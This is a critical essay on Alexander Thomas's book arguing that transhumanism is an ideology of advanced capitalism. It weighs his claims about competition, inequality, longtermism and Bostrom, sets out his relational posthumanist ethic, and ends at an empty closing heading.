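# Alexander Thomas's thesis that transhumanism is an ideology of advanced capitalism

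## The book and what it claims

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to radically enhance human capacities such as lifespan, intelligence and wellbeing. The hope is old, but an organised movement took shape only in the late 1980s. It now has supporters among philosophers, engineers and some of the world's richest technology investors. Its best-known critics say it endangers human nature. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas (2024), a filmmaker and senior lecturer at the University of East London, argues instead that transhumanist hopes repeat the logic of present-day capitalism, and that anyone who recommends enhancement without thinking about capitalism is short-sighted.

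The book grew out of Thomas's 2022 doctoral thesis, which he wrote at the same university under the same main title. The thesis abstract already contains both parts of the argument: transhumanists treat technology as a tool that people can use for any purpose, and they pay too little attention to the society in which it is developing.

### What transhumanists want

Transhumanist aims are usually called the "three supers". Super-longevity means a much longer life, and for some believers an endless one. The longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey hopes to achieve this through biotechnology, while others hope to move a person's mind into a computer. Super-intelligence means raising human intelligence with genes or drugs, or joining brains to computers before machines surpass humans. Super-wellbeing means using technology to eliminate suffering, as the philosopher David Pearce proposes. Thomas finds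 it telling that wellbeing gets less attention than the other two. Anyone can count years, and IQ tests at least purport to measure intelligence, but defining greater wellbeing requires a view of what makes a life good.

Thomas counts anyone who advocates radical technological enhancement as a transhumanist, including people who refuse the label, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. This broad definition lets him discuss the most influential thinkers, but it also makes his thesis harder to defend, because a single political description is less likely to fit all of a more varied group.

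The main political division among transhumanists is between libertarians and technoprogressives. Libertarian transhumanists stress the right of individuals to upgrade themselves and appeal to "morphological freedom", the principle that each person may modify their body or refuse modification. Technoprogressives, whose leading figure is the sociologist James Hughes, want enhancement to be governed democratically and its benefits to be shared widely. The two camps have long argued in public. *Trans-Human Expressway*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, called Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded" and carried a subtitle promising that libertarians would win the future.

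### Advanced capitalism and instrumental reason

By capitalism Thomas means a type of society as well as an economy of private owners and markets. From Marx he takes four "logics", which are roughly pressures that act on everyone in the system whatever they personally want:

- Exchange value: markets put a price on every useful thing, so that things with nothing else in common become comparable.
- Exploitation of labour: employers buy human abilities as commodities and keep the surplus that workers produce, which sets the two classes against each other.
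- Perpetual growth: owners put value in to get more value out, and no amount is ever enough.
- Competition: a firm that ignores a cheaper method loses to one that adopts it, so effort flows into technique.

Thomas uses "advanced capitalism" to mean the form capitalism has taken since about 1980. For about two decades after 1945, Western governments managed demand to limit unemployment and built up welfare states. This approach lost credibility when inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Governments then privatised public services, weakened trade unions and deregulated finance, and managers came to treat the share price as the measure of good management. The ideas behind these changes, known as neoliberalism, owe much to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman.

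Thomas cites the political theorists Jeremy Gilbert and Alex Williams, who argue that an economy based on consumer debt could not have developed without the electronic authorisation of credit cards, which began in 1973. He uses the term "technocapitalism" for the stage of capitalism in which knowledge and digital technology are central to production, so that markets and technology shape each other.

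Thomas connects this account of capitalism to transhumanism through instrumental reason, which is reasoning about the most efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is good. He takes the idea from the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists that included Herbert Marcuse and Theodor Adorno. Marcuse argued that under capitalism people come to see the whole world as raw material for production. Appeals to efficiency sound neutral, so anyone who objects on the basis of another value sounds irrational. Marcuse thought that science and technology could serve other values in a different society, and he did not blame either as such. Thomas agrees, so he does not argue for giving up technology.

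Thomas calls the dominance of this way of thinking "instrumentalism", and he finds it in the idea of enhancement itself. Transhumanists tend to describe an enhanced person as one with more of some measurable capacity, such as years of life, IQ, strength or speed. They leave individuals to decide whether the increase is worth having, just as defenders of markets leave individuals to decide which goods are worth having. Thomas argues that both groups assume improved means will add up to a better society, and that neither has to say what "better" is.

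### Two senses of ideology

Thomas calls transhumanism an ideology, and the word can mean two things. In the ordinary sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs about how the world is and what people should do. Transhumanism clearly fits this definition, and Thomas often means only this, as when he sums it up as an "ideological stance" in favour of upgrading the human condition.

In the critical sense, which comes from the Marxist tradition, an ideology is a body of ideas that helps keep a social order in place by making it seem natural or justified. Thomas has this sense in mind when he writes that laws, technical systems and cultural norms have made the expansion of markets look "natural" when it is contingent. He extends this argument to transhumanism, which he says supplies "a grand narrative that redeems capitalism" from its contradictions and ecological damage.

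Transhumanists' own writing is enough to show that transhumanism is an ideology in the ordinary sense. Showing that it is one in the critical sense requires evidence that transhumanist ideas lead someone to accept capitalism, or to accept it more readily. Thomas offers little such evidence for the general public. He reports that transhumanism has arguably yet to break into mainstream culture and that its political parties have had no serious electoral success. If the ideas justify capitalism to anyone, the most likely audience is the founders, investors and engineers of the technology industry, a small group that directs a great deal of money.

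### How strong the claim is

A claim that transhumanism belongs to capitalism can be weak or strong, and Thomas's wording varies a good deal.

The weakest version of Thomas's claim is that transhumanism resembles advanced capitalism. He states this without reservation on page 216, where he writes that many features of transhumanism "echo the logics of advanced capitalism". Transhumanists and defenders of capitalism both prize growth and efficiency, and both treat the free, rational individual as central. Yet scientists and firms break that individual down into parts they can measure and alter, such as genes, neurons and behavioural data. The parallels are real, but they do not show that one thing caused the other, since both may have a common source. Thomas himself points to a possible one when he traces transhumanism to the Enlightenment, when the French philosopher Condorcet asked, in a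 work published in 1795, whether the human lifespan had any fixed limit.

Thomas makes a stronger claim on the same page, that transhumanism is "at the very least" "a useful narrative for advanced capitalism". He reasons that speculation now lies at the core of production and that transhumanists tell "a story of epic future returns". He asserts this too. The claim could be true even if capitalism had no part in producing transhumanist ideas and no transhumanist meant to serve capitalism.

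Thomas wavers on his strongest claim, which is about the origins of transhumanism. On page 215 he says only that "it would be valid to ask" how far transhumanism is an "outgrowth" of advanced capitalist relations. His answer is mixed, because much transhumanist writing assumes or openly recommends capitalism but technoprogressives dissent. He then falls back on the weaker claim that transhumanism is a "useful narrative". Yet in the book's last sentence, on page 220, he calls transhumanism capitalism's "narcissistic, egomaniacal outgrowth", with no qualification. The pages in between contain no new evidence about where transhumanism came from, so the closing line is best read as rhetoric and the question on page 215 as Thomas's considered position.

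On page 41 he also considers the reverse idea, that "capitalism itself is becoming a transhumanist endeavour". The argument is that the big technology firms now lead the capitalist economy and are committed to projects inspired by transhumanism. Transhumanist ideas would then be shaping the economy, whereas calling transhumanism an outgrowth of capitalism implies the opposite. Thomas says only that it is "possible to claim" this, and he is right to be cautious. Much of his evidence comes from Elise Bohan, a transhumanist who used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and who writes enthusiastically about her movement's influence. Google did hire Kurzweil and back several transhumanist enterprises, but a company can do that and still depend on advertising for its income.

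### What the history supports

The best evidence for a close link between transhumanism and capitalism comes from the Extropians, the libertarian transhumanists who gathered around the philosopher Max More from the late 1980s. They took their name from "extropy", coined as the opposite of entropy, or disorder. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), the historians of political thought Bell and Taillandier show that More drew heavily on Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. More described the free market as the most efficient way to coordinate a society and thought that economic success reflected moral superiority. On their account, most Extropians went further and wanted private contracts to replace the state, including its police and its money. Citing Bohan's research, Thomas adds that members discussed privatising the air and the oceans.

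Transhumanism later gained wealthy backers. Bell and Taillandier name Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel among the billionaires who promote human augmentation and the settlement of space. According to Thomas, such patronage also changed the movement from within. Nick Bostrom and Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to get away from what Bostrom called the "cultishness" of the Extropians. The association later became Humanity+, the largest transhumanist organisation. According to Hughes, by 2009 the original Extropians had replaced its progressive leaders with libertarians, including More and Patri Friedman, with support from organisations backed by Thiel.

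Thomas's only source for the episode is Hughes, who had a stake in it: he had been the association's executive director, and his side lost. Hughes also says that polls of the association's members largely favoured his left-leaning programme. If he is right, the libertarians dominated more because of money and control of the leadership than because of anything in transhumanist belief. That would fit the claim that wealthy people found transhumanism useful, but it would count against the claim that capitalism gave rise to it.

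The earlier history of transhumanism does not fit a simple link with capitalism. H.G. Wells, who in 1902 was already asking what would come after man, was a socialist. So were the British scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, whose books of the 1920s set out much of the later transhumanist programme, including control over evolution, very long lives and the colonisation of space. Bell and Taillandier show that both men thought abolishing capitalism was necessary to transform humanity. Bernal also imagined linking human brains into a shared mind that would absorb the separate individual of liberal society. In Russia the philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, whom Thomas treats as the founder of the movement called Cosmism, taught that the living have a duty to use science to resurrect the dead. He also condemned the plunder of nature for profit. Hughes (2006) wrote that people had associated transhumanism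 with the political Left until the Extropy Institute tied it to libertarianism.

Thomas tells most of this history himself. He replies that the early socialists made the same mistake as their libertarian successors, since they too assumed that scientific progress would bring moral progress. This is a fair point about Haldane and Bernal, but it creates a problem for his thesis. If people who wanted to abolish capitalism also reasoned instrumentally, then instrumental reasoning is not peculiar to capitalism's supporters. A follower of Marcuse could answer that capitalism had already shaped the scientific culture in which those men worked. That may be true, but it would trace the problem to two centuries of industrial society, while Thomas's thesis is about capitalism since 1980.

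Today's technoprogressives are not a strong counterexample to Thomas's thesis. According to Bell and Taillandier, liberalism displaced socialism as the main politics of transhumanism during and after the Cold War, and liberal transhumanists, from social democrats to libertarians, accept a capitalist economy. Bostrom, who is typical of the middle ground, wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. He also argued that markets alone would not protect humanity from extinction, but he did not seek an end to capitalism. The record therefore supports a limited version of Thomas's thesis. Transhumanism is older than advanced capitalism and once had anti-capitalist champions, but most of its prominent advocates now take capitalism for granted.

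Thomas's later work fits this version better than it fits the last line of his book. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas (2025) acknowledges both the socialist pioneers and the social democratic wing. He calls transhumanism the "bedtime story of choice" for many Silicon Valley billionaires. He also writes that the authoritarian right has "parasitically embraced" the techno-utopian politics to which transhumanism belongs, which implies that the right did not create that politics.

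### Testing transhumanists by their own values

The critics whom transhumanists call bioconservatives base their case on human nature. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea and appealed to a "Factor X", a shared human essence that enhancement might destroy. Leon Kass, an adviser to President George W. Bush, foresaw drug-induced contentment and "souls without love and longings". Thomas says that he will give this argument little or no attention. He holds that humans and their tools have always evolved together, a process he calls technogenesis, so there is no untouched human nature to defend. He also draws on critical posthumanism, whose proponents argue that fixed definitions of the human have served to exclude some people. Rojas-Cortés (2024), who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Posthumanism*, also has little patience with critics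 who fear for human nature, "whatever that might mean".

Thomas offers an immanent critique, which tests a doctrine by the values it professes. He takes these values from Max More and Natasha Vita-More, who in 2013 named three things that transhumanists need: inclusivity, plurality and a readiness to keep questioning what they know. Thomas does not dispute any of these, but he argues that people could not realise them if technology goes on developing under advanced capitalism. He says the questioning of knowledge is undermined by what he calls Data Totalitarianism, the drive to turn everything into data for prediction and control. In his account, Transcendent Conformity, the pressure to enhance oneself in whatever way competition rewards, erodes plurality, and Systemic Dehumanization, in which those who cannot keep up come to count for less and less, defeats inclusivity.

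A critique based on transhumanists' own stated principles is harder for them to dismiss than Fukuyama's, which they can reject by saying that they do not share his reverence for human nature. But the three values come from a single sentence by two writers on the Extropian side, and a transhumanist who never accepted them can ignore the argument. Thomas also attacks, from a posthumanist standpoint, the picture of the human that transhumanists inherited from the Enlightenment, so his critique is not purely immanent.

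If Thomas is right, the three values are incompatible with advanced capitalism, and a transhumanist who accepts this can give up either the values or capitalism. Thomas allows in the abstract of his thesis that "radical social reform may be required" to realise the transhumanist principles. Hughes and the other technoprogressives could agree with much of that and remain transhumanists.

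## Competition, and who is left out

Thomas devotes one chapter to plurality and another to inclusivity, two of the values he borrows from Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Both chapters focus on competition. He argues that if people can buy enhancements in a society where they compete for jobs and income, they will have little freedom to live differently, and those who fall behind will come to matter less.

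### The right to refuse

Transhumanists usually appeal to morphological freedom when answering fears that people will be pressured to enhance themselves. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg treats it as a negative right, which protects people from interference by others. He recognises that governments could use enhancement to enforce social norms, and he offers the right as a defence against this.

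Thomas replies that governments are only one source of pressure. In a competitive economy, refusing an enhancement could leave a person "socially and economically moribund", so everyone who has access must in effect take part. This is called Transcendent Conformity because people have to transcend their present abilities to conform. The right to refuse does little to help them, since no one has violated it.

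An example, not Thomas's own, shows how this could happen. Two equally good candidates apply for a job that is worth 10 to each of them. Each can take a drug that sharpens concentration, but taking it subtracts 2 from that candidate's outcome. If neither takes it, each has an even chance of the job and expects 5. If only one takes it, that candidate gets the job and ends up with 8, while the other gets nothing. If both take it, their chances are even again, but each loses 2 and expects 3.

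| Who takes the drug | Drug only improves the chance of the job | Drug also brings a health benefit worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 each | 5 each |
| One | 8 for the user, 0 for the other | 12 for the user, 0 for the other |
| Both | 3 each | 7 each |

When the drug only improves a candidate's chance of getting the job, each candidate does better by taking it, whatever the other does. Taking it yields 8 instead of 5 if the rival abstains, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival takes it too. Both therefore take it and end up worse off than if the drug had never existed. Each has a legal right to refuse, but that right doesn't change the payoffs.

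Suppose the drug also gives anyone who takes it a health benefit worth 4. Competition still pushes both candidates to take it, but each now expects 7 rather than the original 5. They gain overall whenever the health benefit is greater than the cost. The harm done by competition therefore depends on how much of an enhancement's value comes from being ahead of other people. Extra years of healthy life are good for someone even if everyone else gets them too. Thomas prefers an example at the other extreme, from the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz. A better memory helps in an exam until everyone else has one, just as standing on one's toes in a crowd stops helping once everyone does it. But a better memory also helps people learn, and Thomas does not try to work out how much of any real enhancement's benefit depends on being ahead of others.

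Part of his argument holds even when the benefits are real. A candidate who objects on principle to the healthy version of the drug still drops from 5 to 0 if the rival takes it. Competition can therefore reduce plurality by heavily penalizing people who refuse, even when everyone who complies gains.

Thomas also cites Sarewitz's remark that the most enhanced people today are probably American military personnel, and that few people would want to change places with them in combat. An army can greatly increase what a soldier can do without improving the soldier's life. High-frequency trading, in which firms' algorithms buy and sell faster than any human can react, is closer to the job example. The literary theorist Katherine Hayles, whose account Thomas follows, argues that this race for speed contributes nothing to the real economy and has made markets more prone to sudden failures.

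An enforced ban on the drug could free the two candidates from their trap and leave each with 5, but states have no one to enforce such a ban. Thomas quotes an open letter on autonomous weapons whose signatories warned that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. He also cites the novelist Vernor Vinge, who feared that rival states would develop superintelligent AI as "the ultimate weapon" and would have no time for the caution it required.

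Some transhumanists have reached the same diagnosis. Scott Alexander, who calls himself a transhumanist, wrote a well-known essay in 2014 about traps in which competitors must sacrifice whatever they value in order to keep up. He thought people could not coordinate well enough to hold these traps back for long, and he hoped that a friendly superintelligence would suppress competition permanently. Thomas finds a "fascist undertone" in this hope for a benevolent dictator. He denies that conformity is inevitable and wants people to resist the pressure and change the conditions that produce it.

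### The independent chooser

The candidates in the example know what they are doing and would both welcome a ban, but the philosopher Byung-Chul Han describes people who would not want one. He argues that under neoliberalism people see themselves as projects to improve endlessly. They adopt the market's measure of success, push themselves to meet it and experience the pressure as freedom. Han calls this "auto-exploitation", and Thomas concludes that it has prepared people to accept enhancement on capitalism's terms.

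Han may be right about many people, but his theory is hard to test. If reluctant users are evidence that the market coerces people, and enthusiastic users are evidence that it has captured their minds, then nothing an enhanced person says could count against him. The argument in Transcendent Conformity does not depend on this theory, because competition can trap even people who understand their situation.

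Thomas's more philosophical objection to Sandberg is that no one chooses independently in the first place. He draws on the feminist theorist Karen Barad, who argues that separate agents emerge through their relations with each other and with the material world, rather than existing before they interact. Barad calls this process "intra-action". These relations limit what people can do without determining it, so people still bear responsibility for their part.

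Hayles makes a similar case from cognitive science. Conscious thought depends on a great deal of processing that never becomes conscious, and people now share much of their thinking with machines that interpret information and select responses. Hayles calls these combinations of people and devices "cognitive assemblages". Digital media can act on a person's feelings in the fraction of a second before the person is aware of them, and companies can profit from this. Thomas concludes that it makes no sense to think of a free individual who stands apart from technology and uses it as a tool.

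A defender of morphological freedom could accept most of this. People's religious beliefs also come largely from their upbringing and company, but that is no argument against freedom of religion. A right to refuse is useful to anyone able to say no, wherever the wish to refuse came from. Barad and Hayles give good reasons to think the right is not enough. Thomas goes further and calls it an "entirely inapt premise" for resisting coercive power. Yet when he discusses a proposal to make moral enhancement compulsory, he objects that it would override people's will, which is what morphological freedom forbids.

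### Concentrations and expulsions

"Systemic Dehumanization" begins with people who cannot keep up. Thomas relies on the sociologist Saskia Sassen for the economic side of the argument. She characterises global capitalism since the 1980s by "concentrations" and "expulsions". Complex financial instruments, new technology and cooperative governments help rich people and firms concentrate wealth, while other people lose their place in the economy and in society. Sassen adds that the system is so complex and decentralised that the people it expels can hardly identify an oppressor to rise against.

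Thomas uses figures from the economist Joseph Stiglitz to show that income has become concentrated at the top. The richest 1 per cent of Americans had an average income of $469,403 in 1980 and $1,260,508 in 2014, a rise of 169 per cent after inflation, and their share of national income grew from 10 to 21 per cent. The average for the richest 0.1 per cent rose by 281 per cent, to about $6.1 million. As evidence of expulsion, Thomas cites roughly 60,000 deaths during migration between 2014 and 2023, and 335,000 deaths in the UK between 2012 and 2019 that researchers linked to cuts in health and social care.

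The income figures stop ten years before the book appeared, but they show a large rise in inequality. Thomas expects powerful enhancements to increase it further. If only one of the two candidates can afford the drug, that candidate always wins and can use the higher income to buy the next advantage. Whether this happens depends on what enhancements cost and who pays for them. A cheap pill could reach most people even in a very unequal country, but an expensive genetic treatment probably would not unless the state provided it.

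Expulsion would go much further if employers no longer needed most people's labour. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not predict how many of those jobs would disappear, so Thomas overstates their finding when he reports that 47 per cent of jobs "will likely not exist within the next decade or two".

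Thomas gives a fair hearing to Aaron Benanav, who disputes that automation is the cause of today's shortage of good jobs. Benanav blames slow growth in output and points out that it has led to low-paid service work and underemployment, not mass unemployment. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. A large population whose labour nobody needs is therefore still a prediction.

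### Whose lives count

Thomas argues that some transhumanist ideas would make such people easier to treat as expendable. The three thinkers he discusses at length propose quite different things.

Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who often writes with Ingmar Persson, bases his case for moral enhancement on the danger of extinction. He argues that human moral instincts, which evolved in small groups, are too weak for a world in which a lone fanatic might build a weapon that kills millions. Persson and Savulescu therefore want to make people more altruistic and more just, using biological means if these prove effective. In 2008 they wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. They have also argued that states should set aside the right to privacy and carry out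 extensive surveillance. Thomas gives another reason why few people would volunteer, which is that a more altruistic person could lose out to a ruthless one in a competitive society.

Thomas is right about the compulsion and the surveillance, but he makes the programme sound more biological than it is. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* notes that Persson and Savulescu allowed from the beginning that moral enhancement might come from traditional moral education. Thomas also says that they "propose" an infallible "God-machine" to settle moral questions, but the machine comes from a thought experiment about how much freedom people would lose if it stopped them from forming gravely immoral intentions. His best objection is that whoever ran a compulsory programme would decide what counted as moral. An authoritarian government could decide that public protest was a symptom of antisocial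 personality disorder.

The sociologist Steve Fuller is much more extreme. He and Veronika Lipinska want governments to encourage people to take risks with their own bodies for the sake of progress, and they accept that many would come to harm. In *Nietzschean Meditations* (2019), Fuller writes that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is neither sufficient nor necessary for being human. Animals and machines could qualify, and every candidate would have to meet certain criteria. He also proposes "necronomics", a policy for getting the most social value out of death. He compares people who reject transhumanism to zombies, whom one can either kill or enable "to be fully alive".

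Thomas concludes that Fuller has "genocidal ambitions" and grants a right to life only to transhumanists. The passages he quotes do not fully support this. In the zombie passage, Fuller offers conversion as an alternative to killing. Thomas also finds a justification of murder, but Fuller writes that some murders "may even come to be routinely defended", which reads as a prediction. Fuller does make human status conditional, though, and anyone who failed his test would lose the protection that people now have simply because they are human. Thomas concedes that most transhumanists would not accept Fuller's ideas in full, so these passages are weak evidence about the movement.

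Nick Bostrom matters more because his work on existential risk has been widely influential. An existential risk is one that threatens to end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently destroy its potential. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that even a minuscule reduction in existential risk would be worth far more than a billion human lives, because he counted all the people, including digital ones, who might live if humanity's descendants settled space. Thomas objects that anyone who trusts such calculations can dismiss wars and genocides as minor episodes, as long as someone survives to carry on. Olle Häggström, whom Thomas counts among the longtermists (people who give priority to the far future), had a similar worry. The calculation reminded him too much of the saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, which people have used to excuse atrocities.

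Bostrom did attach conditions to his argument. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he first addressed it to utilitarians who care about total wellbeing and are neutral about risk. He later offered the priority on existential risk as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern. MacAskill and Assadi, who wrote the 2026 article, are longtermists themselves but reject this rule. They argue that people can also improve the distant future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. Their argument partly addresses Thomas's complaint that longtermists rarely question existing structures.

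Another longtermist, Nick Beckstead, made the argument that best fits the charge of dehumanisation. He wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal", because workers in rich countries are more productive and innovate more. Thomas says longtermists have used this to justify moving resources from the poor to the rich. Saving a life usually costs much less in a poor country, so other things are rarely equal, but Beckstead does rank lives partly by their economic output.

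Thomas is less reliable on Bostrom's view of surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what could protect civilisation if an invention allowed almost anyone to destroy a city. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Thomas says that Bostrom "advocates" this world and is "deaf to the irony" of the name, but Bostrom explains in a note that the Orwellian-sounding name is intentional. He lists dangers such as despotism and enforced conformity, and he offers no judgment on whether the benefits outweigh them. He does say his argument is a reason to develop such powers, and he considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby. A critic can fairly object to that, but it falls short of advocating the panopticon.

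Thomas also reports a 1990s email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. In *Apology for an Old Email* (January 2023), Bostrom repudiated the message completely, said it had not represented his views even then, and added that he had apologised within 24 hours of writing it. Thomas complains that the apology failed to denounce the racist claim, because Bostrom left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. That is true, but Thomas omits the preceding passage, in which Bostrom blames unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare for some disparities in cognitive capacity and calls this "a huge moral travesty". Thomas also does not mention that Oxford University investigated and concluded in August 2023 that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology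 was sincere.

### The inference to genocide

Thomas infers the risk of genocide from the combination of Savulescu's, Bostrom's and Fuller's ideas with the economy he describes. Savulescu and Bostrom do not recommend genocide, and Fuller's remarks about zombies stop short of proposing it. Thomas follows the genocide scholar Louise Wise, who argues that genocide develops gradually out of social conditions rather than simply erupting when a wicked leader takes power. The conditions that worry Thomas are extreme wealth at the top, large numbers of people whose labour nobody needs, ideas that place those people outside moral concern, and very powerful weapons. He takes a possible outcome from Peter Frase, who imagines a ruling class that no longer depends on workers and finds it easier to exterminate the poor than to police them.

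Thomas admits that the mass killing that would justify fears of genocide may not be happening yet, but he argues that technology is changing so fast that the usual warning signs would come too late. Wise's approach can help people notice danger early, but it is much less useful for judging how great the danger is. Many societies have had severe inequality, despised minorities and powerful weapons, but most have not committed genocide, and Thomas does not say what would lead some societies to genocide and not others.

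Bostrom considered a mechanism very like Frase's in a note to his 2019 paper. If robots replaced workers and an AI police force could put down any revolt, a ruler would have less to lose by killing much of the population. But he thought the ruler would often have less to gain as well, because the police would keep the ruler in power anyway and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living for a small fraction of national income. The ruler would still have to be willing to spend it, and Thomas doubts that a wealthy elite would be. His main evidence is how rich countries treat migrants now.

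## Thomas's alternative and the reviewers' verdicts

In chapter 7, Thomas sketches an ethic that might help people avoid the outcomes he fears. He calls it "Virtual Relational Anthropaporia", and it rests on three fairly simple ideas: people already have ties to the future they are making, they exist through their relations with other beings, and nobody has the final word on what a human is or should become.

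Thomas starts from a distinction made by Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, between scientific knowledge and what people learn by living. Science makes progress in finding means, but it cannot determine what ends they should serve. Thomas cites the two world wars as proof that technical progress does not bring ethical progress. In practice the two kinds of knowledge always mix, since every machine embodies somebody's values. Ethical progress is harder because there is no moral truth to discover, so people have to construct their ethics from experience.

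### Unpacking the name

"Relational" comes from critical posthumanism, which rejects the idea that humans are separate, rational individuals ranked above the rest of nature. Its leading writers include Rosi Braidotti, Donna Haraway and Karen Barad. They agree with transhumanists that humans have no fixed essence. Transhumanists conclude from this that it is acceptable to upgrade people, but critical posthumanists think it raises the question of who decides what counts as an upgrade.

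The philosopher Janina Loh describes critical posthumanist ethics as "inclusive". Inclusive ethics begins with the relations that make an agent what it is, whereas much Western moral philosophy begins with the agent, usually a human one. On this view, the job candidate who takes a concentration drug is exercising a personal right, but is also changing the rival's prospects and what employers will expect of later applicants.

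Braidotti writes that critical posthumanists share a "compassionate acknowledgement" of their dependence on human and non-human others. But dependence alone is not a reason for compassion, since a parasite depends on its host. Thomas admits that reasoning cannot turn his ethic into a fact. He quotes Barad's view that the call to be responsible is part of the fabric of the world, but this will persuade only readers who already feel that call.

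Braidotti uses "virtual" to mean possibilities that the present contains but has not yet realised. Thomas wants people to take these possibilities seriously without claiming to know where history is going, and he objects to transhumanists who use the promise of a glorious future to excuse harm along the way. He also likes "deep time", the immense stretches of time before and after human existence, because thinking about it encourages humility.

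"Anthropaporia" joins the Greek *anthropos*, meaning human, to *aporia*, a contradiction that reasoning cannot resolve. Thomas uses it to say that the human condition can change, that people must keep criticising any plan for changing it, including the reasoning behind the plan, and that they must resist whatever is inhuman.

He then argues that enhancement must mean "improving our capacity for compassionate relations" (p. 206) and rejects the idea that it consists in raising instrumental capacities (p. 213). By this standard, twenty extra years of healthy life would be an enhancement only if people also came to treat each other and other species better. A transhumanist could fairly reply that whoever gets those years is better off either way.

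Persson and Savulescu want to make people more altruistic, and a drug that really did so would also seem to fit the definition, though Thomas dislikes the idea. He could answer that compassion, as he understands it, belongs to whole networks of relations, so a pill can't produce it in one person. But then he needs a way to tell whether a society has become more compassionate, and he doesn't offer one.

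### Pearce's button

Thomas recognises that compassion can also go badly wrong. His example is David Pearce, the transhumanist whose values are closest to his own. Pearce's plan to eliminate suffering includes wild animals, so it would mean genetically altering predators and controlling the fertility of other species. In a thought experiment, Pearce said that to end suffering he would press a button that would instantly destroy all sentient life.

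Thomas calls this mass murder on an unprecedented scale. He blames two things that Pearce adds to compassion: a calculation in which suffering outweighs joy, and the confidence that one person may decide for every living thing. The more powerful a technology is, the more completely its users can impose their values on everyone else. Thomas has the same worry about Bostrom's "singleton", a world with a single decision-making agency at the top.

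This is the most convincing argument in the chapter, because it explains why people with very powerful tools need humility as well as kindness. It works less well against Pearce's milder proposals. Thomas says that peaceful, re-engineered lions would be "mind-controlled automatons", which explains what the lions would lose. But the animals that lions eat have interests too, and leaving predators alone favours the lions. Relational compassion provides no way to choose between the two.

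### Adorno's rule

Thomas turns to Adorno for a firmer limit. Adorno doubted that people living under capitalism could see clearly what a good life would be. He also distrusted universal principles, because people who are certain of them stop listening to others. But he still saw a use for moral philosophy. We may not know the absolute good, he said, "but what the inhuman is we know very well indeed". His model was a new categorical imperative, or unconditional moral command, that Auschwitz must not be repeated. He also said that progress today simply means avoiding total catastrophe.

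Adorno's rule doesn't need a shared theory of the good, because people who disagree about religion or the best way to live can still agree that a death camp is an atrocity. It would also forbid the sacrifices that Fuller and Lipinska are prepared to accept in the name of progress. It helps much less when people disagree about which option is inhuman. Pearce, for example, thinks it is cruel to leave nature as it is.

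The aim of avoiding total catastrophe is also close to Bostrom's. But Bostrom reaches it by adding up future lives, whereas Adorno's command refers to a particular crime that no number of future people could justify repeating. Thomas infers that people should take a precautionary stance towards new technology. He does not explain how to weigh the harms of caution, such as deaths from delaying a treatment that worked.

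### Capitalism or reason?

Thomas relies on two accounts of where domination comes from, and they are hard to reconcile. On page 36 he attributes to the whole Frankfurt School the view that "rational domination" is a contingent outcome of capitalism and does not follow from reason as such. This is Marcuse's position. On page 209, however, Thomas quotes Horkheimer and Adorno's claim that the very concept of enlightenment thinking "already contains the germ of the regression". Thomas adds that all knowledge, including ethical reasoning, carries the potential for barbarity.

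On the same page, Adorno denies that reason has one layer that dominates nature and another that makes peace with it, which is a problem for Thomas's own division between instrumental and ethical reason. Thomas can rightly reply that he has always treated the two as intertwined, but then he cannot rely on ethical reason to restrain instrumental reason unless something also restrains ethical reason. His answer is that people should be humble, expecting their moral judgments to be fallible and staying open to other views.

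One can reconcile the two accounts by saying that reason always carries the danger and capitalism makes it far worse. Adorno would probably accept this, since he too blamed capitalism for war, racism and genocide. But this reading weakens the link between transhumanism and capitalism. If Marcuse is right, people might use the same technologies well in a different economy, but if the danger lies in reason itself, a socialist society would have to guard against it too. That fits the fact that socialists such as Haldane and Bernal had transhumanist hopes.

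### A reviewer who goes further than the book

Two academic reviews, one from Chile and one from Poland, are too few to show what the field thinks of the book, and they differ sharply. Rojas-Cortés, a philosopher and doctoral student at the University of Chile, raises no objections. He finds it refreshing that Thomas does not appeal to human nature. He most praises chapter 2, *The Logics and Trajectories of Advanced Capitalism*, calling it one of the most powerful critiques of transhumanism in academic literature. He repeats Thomas's charges against Fuller and Bostrom without testing them.

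Rojas-Cortés concludes that "there is no transhumanism without advanced capitalism". This is historically wrong, because Haldane and Bernal were writing half a century before advanced capitalism began. But he may mean that transhumanist projects need capitalism to become real, since he calls capitalist logics the "condition of possibility" for transhumanism.

Thomas is also more careful on that point than the reviewer, whose slogan allows for no doubt or dissent. He writes on page 32 that transhumanist aims may not keep developing in a capitalist setting, and on page 214 that nothing guarantees capitalism will realise them. He also notes that the technoprogressives dissent.

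### Which transhumanism, and which capitalism?

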